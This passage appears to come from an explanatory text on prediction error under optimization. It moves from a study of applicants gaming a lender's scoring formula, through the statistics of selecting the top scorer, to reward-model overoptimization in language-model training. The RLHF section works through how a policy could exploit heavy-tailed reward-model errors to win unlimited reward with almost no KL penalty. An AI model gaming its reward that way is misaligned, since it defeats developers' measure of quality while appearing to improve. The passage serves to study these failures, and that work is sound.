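| Forecast for the disclosed formula | 7.78 | 4.02 |

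Disclosing the standard formula raised its error by 23%. The disclosed robust formula's error was only 9.3% higher than that of the undisclosed standard formula. The difference in error between the two disclosed formulas was statistically significant overall (p = 0.021), but not for income alone (p = 0.495).

The researchers' forecast for the robust model was close, but people did much less damage to the standard model than predicted. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the direction of self-interested error is predictable, but it gives weaker evidence that the size is. The phone data explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so the models had little accuracy to lose.

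A lender may face people more determined than the participants. Björkegren and colleagues recount a news report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for months, then took $30,000 in one day. A model built around the costs of ordinary borrowers would not account for him.

Most lenders cannot run a 1,557-person experiment to learn these costs. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) also estimates them from a survey that asked how people would respond to incentives. For the disclosed income formula, the predicted error was 3.88 with the standard model, 3.64 with the survey's cost estimates and 3.59 with the experiment's. For intelligence, the survey's estimates brought no improvement.

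### The best of 1,000

An error can also become harmful because a search selects it. Suppose a bank scores 1,000 applicants, and each score is the sum of a true value and an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The errors average about zero across all the applicants, but the bank picks the one with the highest score.

The largest of 1,000 standard normal values is 3.24 on average. The scores have a variance of 2, so the winning score averages $3.24 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 4.6$. True value and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average half of the winning score is error. The winner's expected true value is therefore 2.3, while the highest true value among the applicants averages 3.24.

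This is the same calculation that shrinks a regression slope. The reliability ratio is 0.5, and multiplying the winning score by 0.5 gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's true value. The correction can change the winner only if some scores are more reliable than others. For example, a score of 4 with an error variance of 1 implies a true value of 2 on average, while a score of 3 with an error variance of 0.25 implies 2.4.

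With a million applicants, the winning score rises to about 6.9 and the winner's true value to 3.4. A wider search finds larger errors but also better applicants. That changes when the error has a heavy tail, meaning very large values are rare but much more common than under the normal distribution.

Suppose an error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ for any $t$ above 1. Subtracting its average of 1.5 gives it a mean of zero and leaves its variance at 0.75, which is less than that of the normal error. But the largest of 1,000 such errors is typically around 10, and the largest of a million around 100, while true values hardly ever exceed 5. The winner is therefore almost always someone with a very large error and an ordinary true value. The winner's expected true value is about 0.4 with 1,000 applicants and 0.04 with a million, so widening the search makes the choice worse.

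### Training a language model against a reward model

Developers of language models run a search of this kind on a large scale when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback. They ask people which of two answers is better, train a reward model to predict these preferences, and then train the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward. The reward model always contains some error, so developers usually penalize the language model for moving far from its original behaviour. They measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\text{new probability}/\text{old probability})$ over the new model's answers. For comparison, generating 1,000 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward gives a KL divergence of about 5.9.

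Whether this penalty is enough depends on the tail of the error, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error has a light tail, relaxing the penalty lets the best policy (the trained model's way of answering) reach any level of true quality. If it has a heavy tail, some policies get an arbitrarily high reward but are no better than the original model.

An error that exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ shows how this can happen. If the model answers as before 99% of the time and otherwise gives answers that the reward model overrates by more than 10,000, the average reward rises by about 100. The original model gave such answers with probability $10^{-12}$, so the KL divergence is about $0.01 \times \log(10^{10})$, or 0.23. Using errors above 100 million in only 0.01% of answers raises the average reward by 10,000, reduces the divergence to about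 0.005, and leaves the other 99.99% of answers as good as before. With ever larger errors in ever fewer answers, the reward can grow without limit while the penalty almost disappears. If the error were normal, the first of these policies would have a KL divergence of about 500,000.

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models, and the errors looked light-tailed. They warn that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed errors, because heavy tails are common in practice.

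Optimization can lower quality in practice even so. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this by letting a "gold" reward model stand in for human judgement and training a second reward model, the proxy, to imitate it. As language models optimized the proxy's score, the gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

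$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model's size and training data. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for instance, quality peaks at a KL divergence of 7.4 and is back at its starting level by 55. Larger language models gained less from the optimization but overoptimized by about the same amount. A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence without measurably improving the gold score.

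Training against a reward model can turn its scattered errors into systematic ones. Suppose a reward model slightly overrates long answers. The original model writes both long and short answers, so the errors largely cancel. After training, nearly all the answers are long, so the reward model overrates nearly all of them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in answer quality in methods that train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on length, but correcting for length did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

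More recent work asks how much the amount of comparison data matters. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the achievable performance grows roughly like

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. The researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. Ignoring constants, 10,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 9.2, and further optimization brings no benefit. Supporting twice that divergence would take 100 million comparisons and improve performance by only 41%. The law describes what is achievable, so it is compatible with a particular training run getting worse after the limit.

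### Whether strong optimization makes every error adversarial

A strong enough search turns some errors into adversarial ones, because it finds the worst flaws in a score just as an attacker would. One could argue from these results that this is true of any error, but that argument relies on premises that often fail.

Choosing by score favours overrated candidates only if the errors differ between candidates. If a form leaves a bonus of 500 out of every file, all the incomes are wrong but their order doesn't change, so no amount of searching can exploit the error.

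The argument also depends on error coming to make up most of the winning score as the search widens. This happens with the heavy-tailed error above, but with normal errors its share stays at one half. If no error can exceed 1 in either direction, the winner's true value is always within 2 of the best available. The search must also reach the extreme errors, which it may not do with ten candidates or a tight KL limit.

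Even a large error need not mean a bad choice. An attacker who could pick any of the 1,000 applicants would pick the worst, with a true value of about −3.2, whereas the highest scorer averages 2.3. For jointly normal values, a search does worse than a random pick only if

$$\text{Cov}(\text{true value},\ \text{error}) < -\text{Var}(\text{true value}),$$

which means that the error falls by more than 1 for each unit by which the true value rises. For example, if the errors have a variance of 4 and a correlation of −0.75 with the true values, the winner still scores about 4.6 but has an expected true value of −1.1. The applicants who all reported exactly 3,400 are right at this limit. Each overstated by precisely the amount they fell short, so their reports contain no information about which of them earns more.

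Independent normal error never makes a wider search worse, so it cannot by itself explain the fall in quality in the 2022 experiments. The reward models may have tended to overrate worse answers, for instance if padding makes an answer worse but raises its score.

Errors produced by selection do not meet the last premise, because the search that produced them has finished. They cannot adapt to whatever the analyst does, as an attacker's errors would. If the bank measures the winner again with a new independent error, the second score averages 2.3, which shows that the first was exaggerated. If it measures all 1,000 applicants twice and ranks them by their average score, the winner's expected true value rises to about 2.6. Measuring again might not correct the error from a forged payslip, because the applicant might forge the next one too.

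A developer can similarly collect new human comparisons of the optimized model's answers, which will show that the reward model overrates length. But training the language model against the corrected reward model starts another search, which can find errors the new comparisons did not cover.
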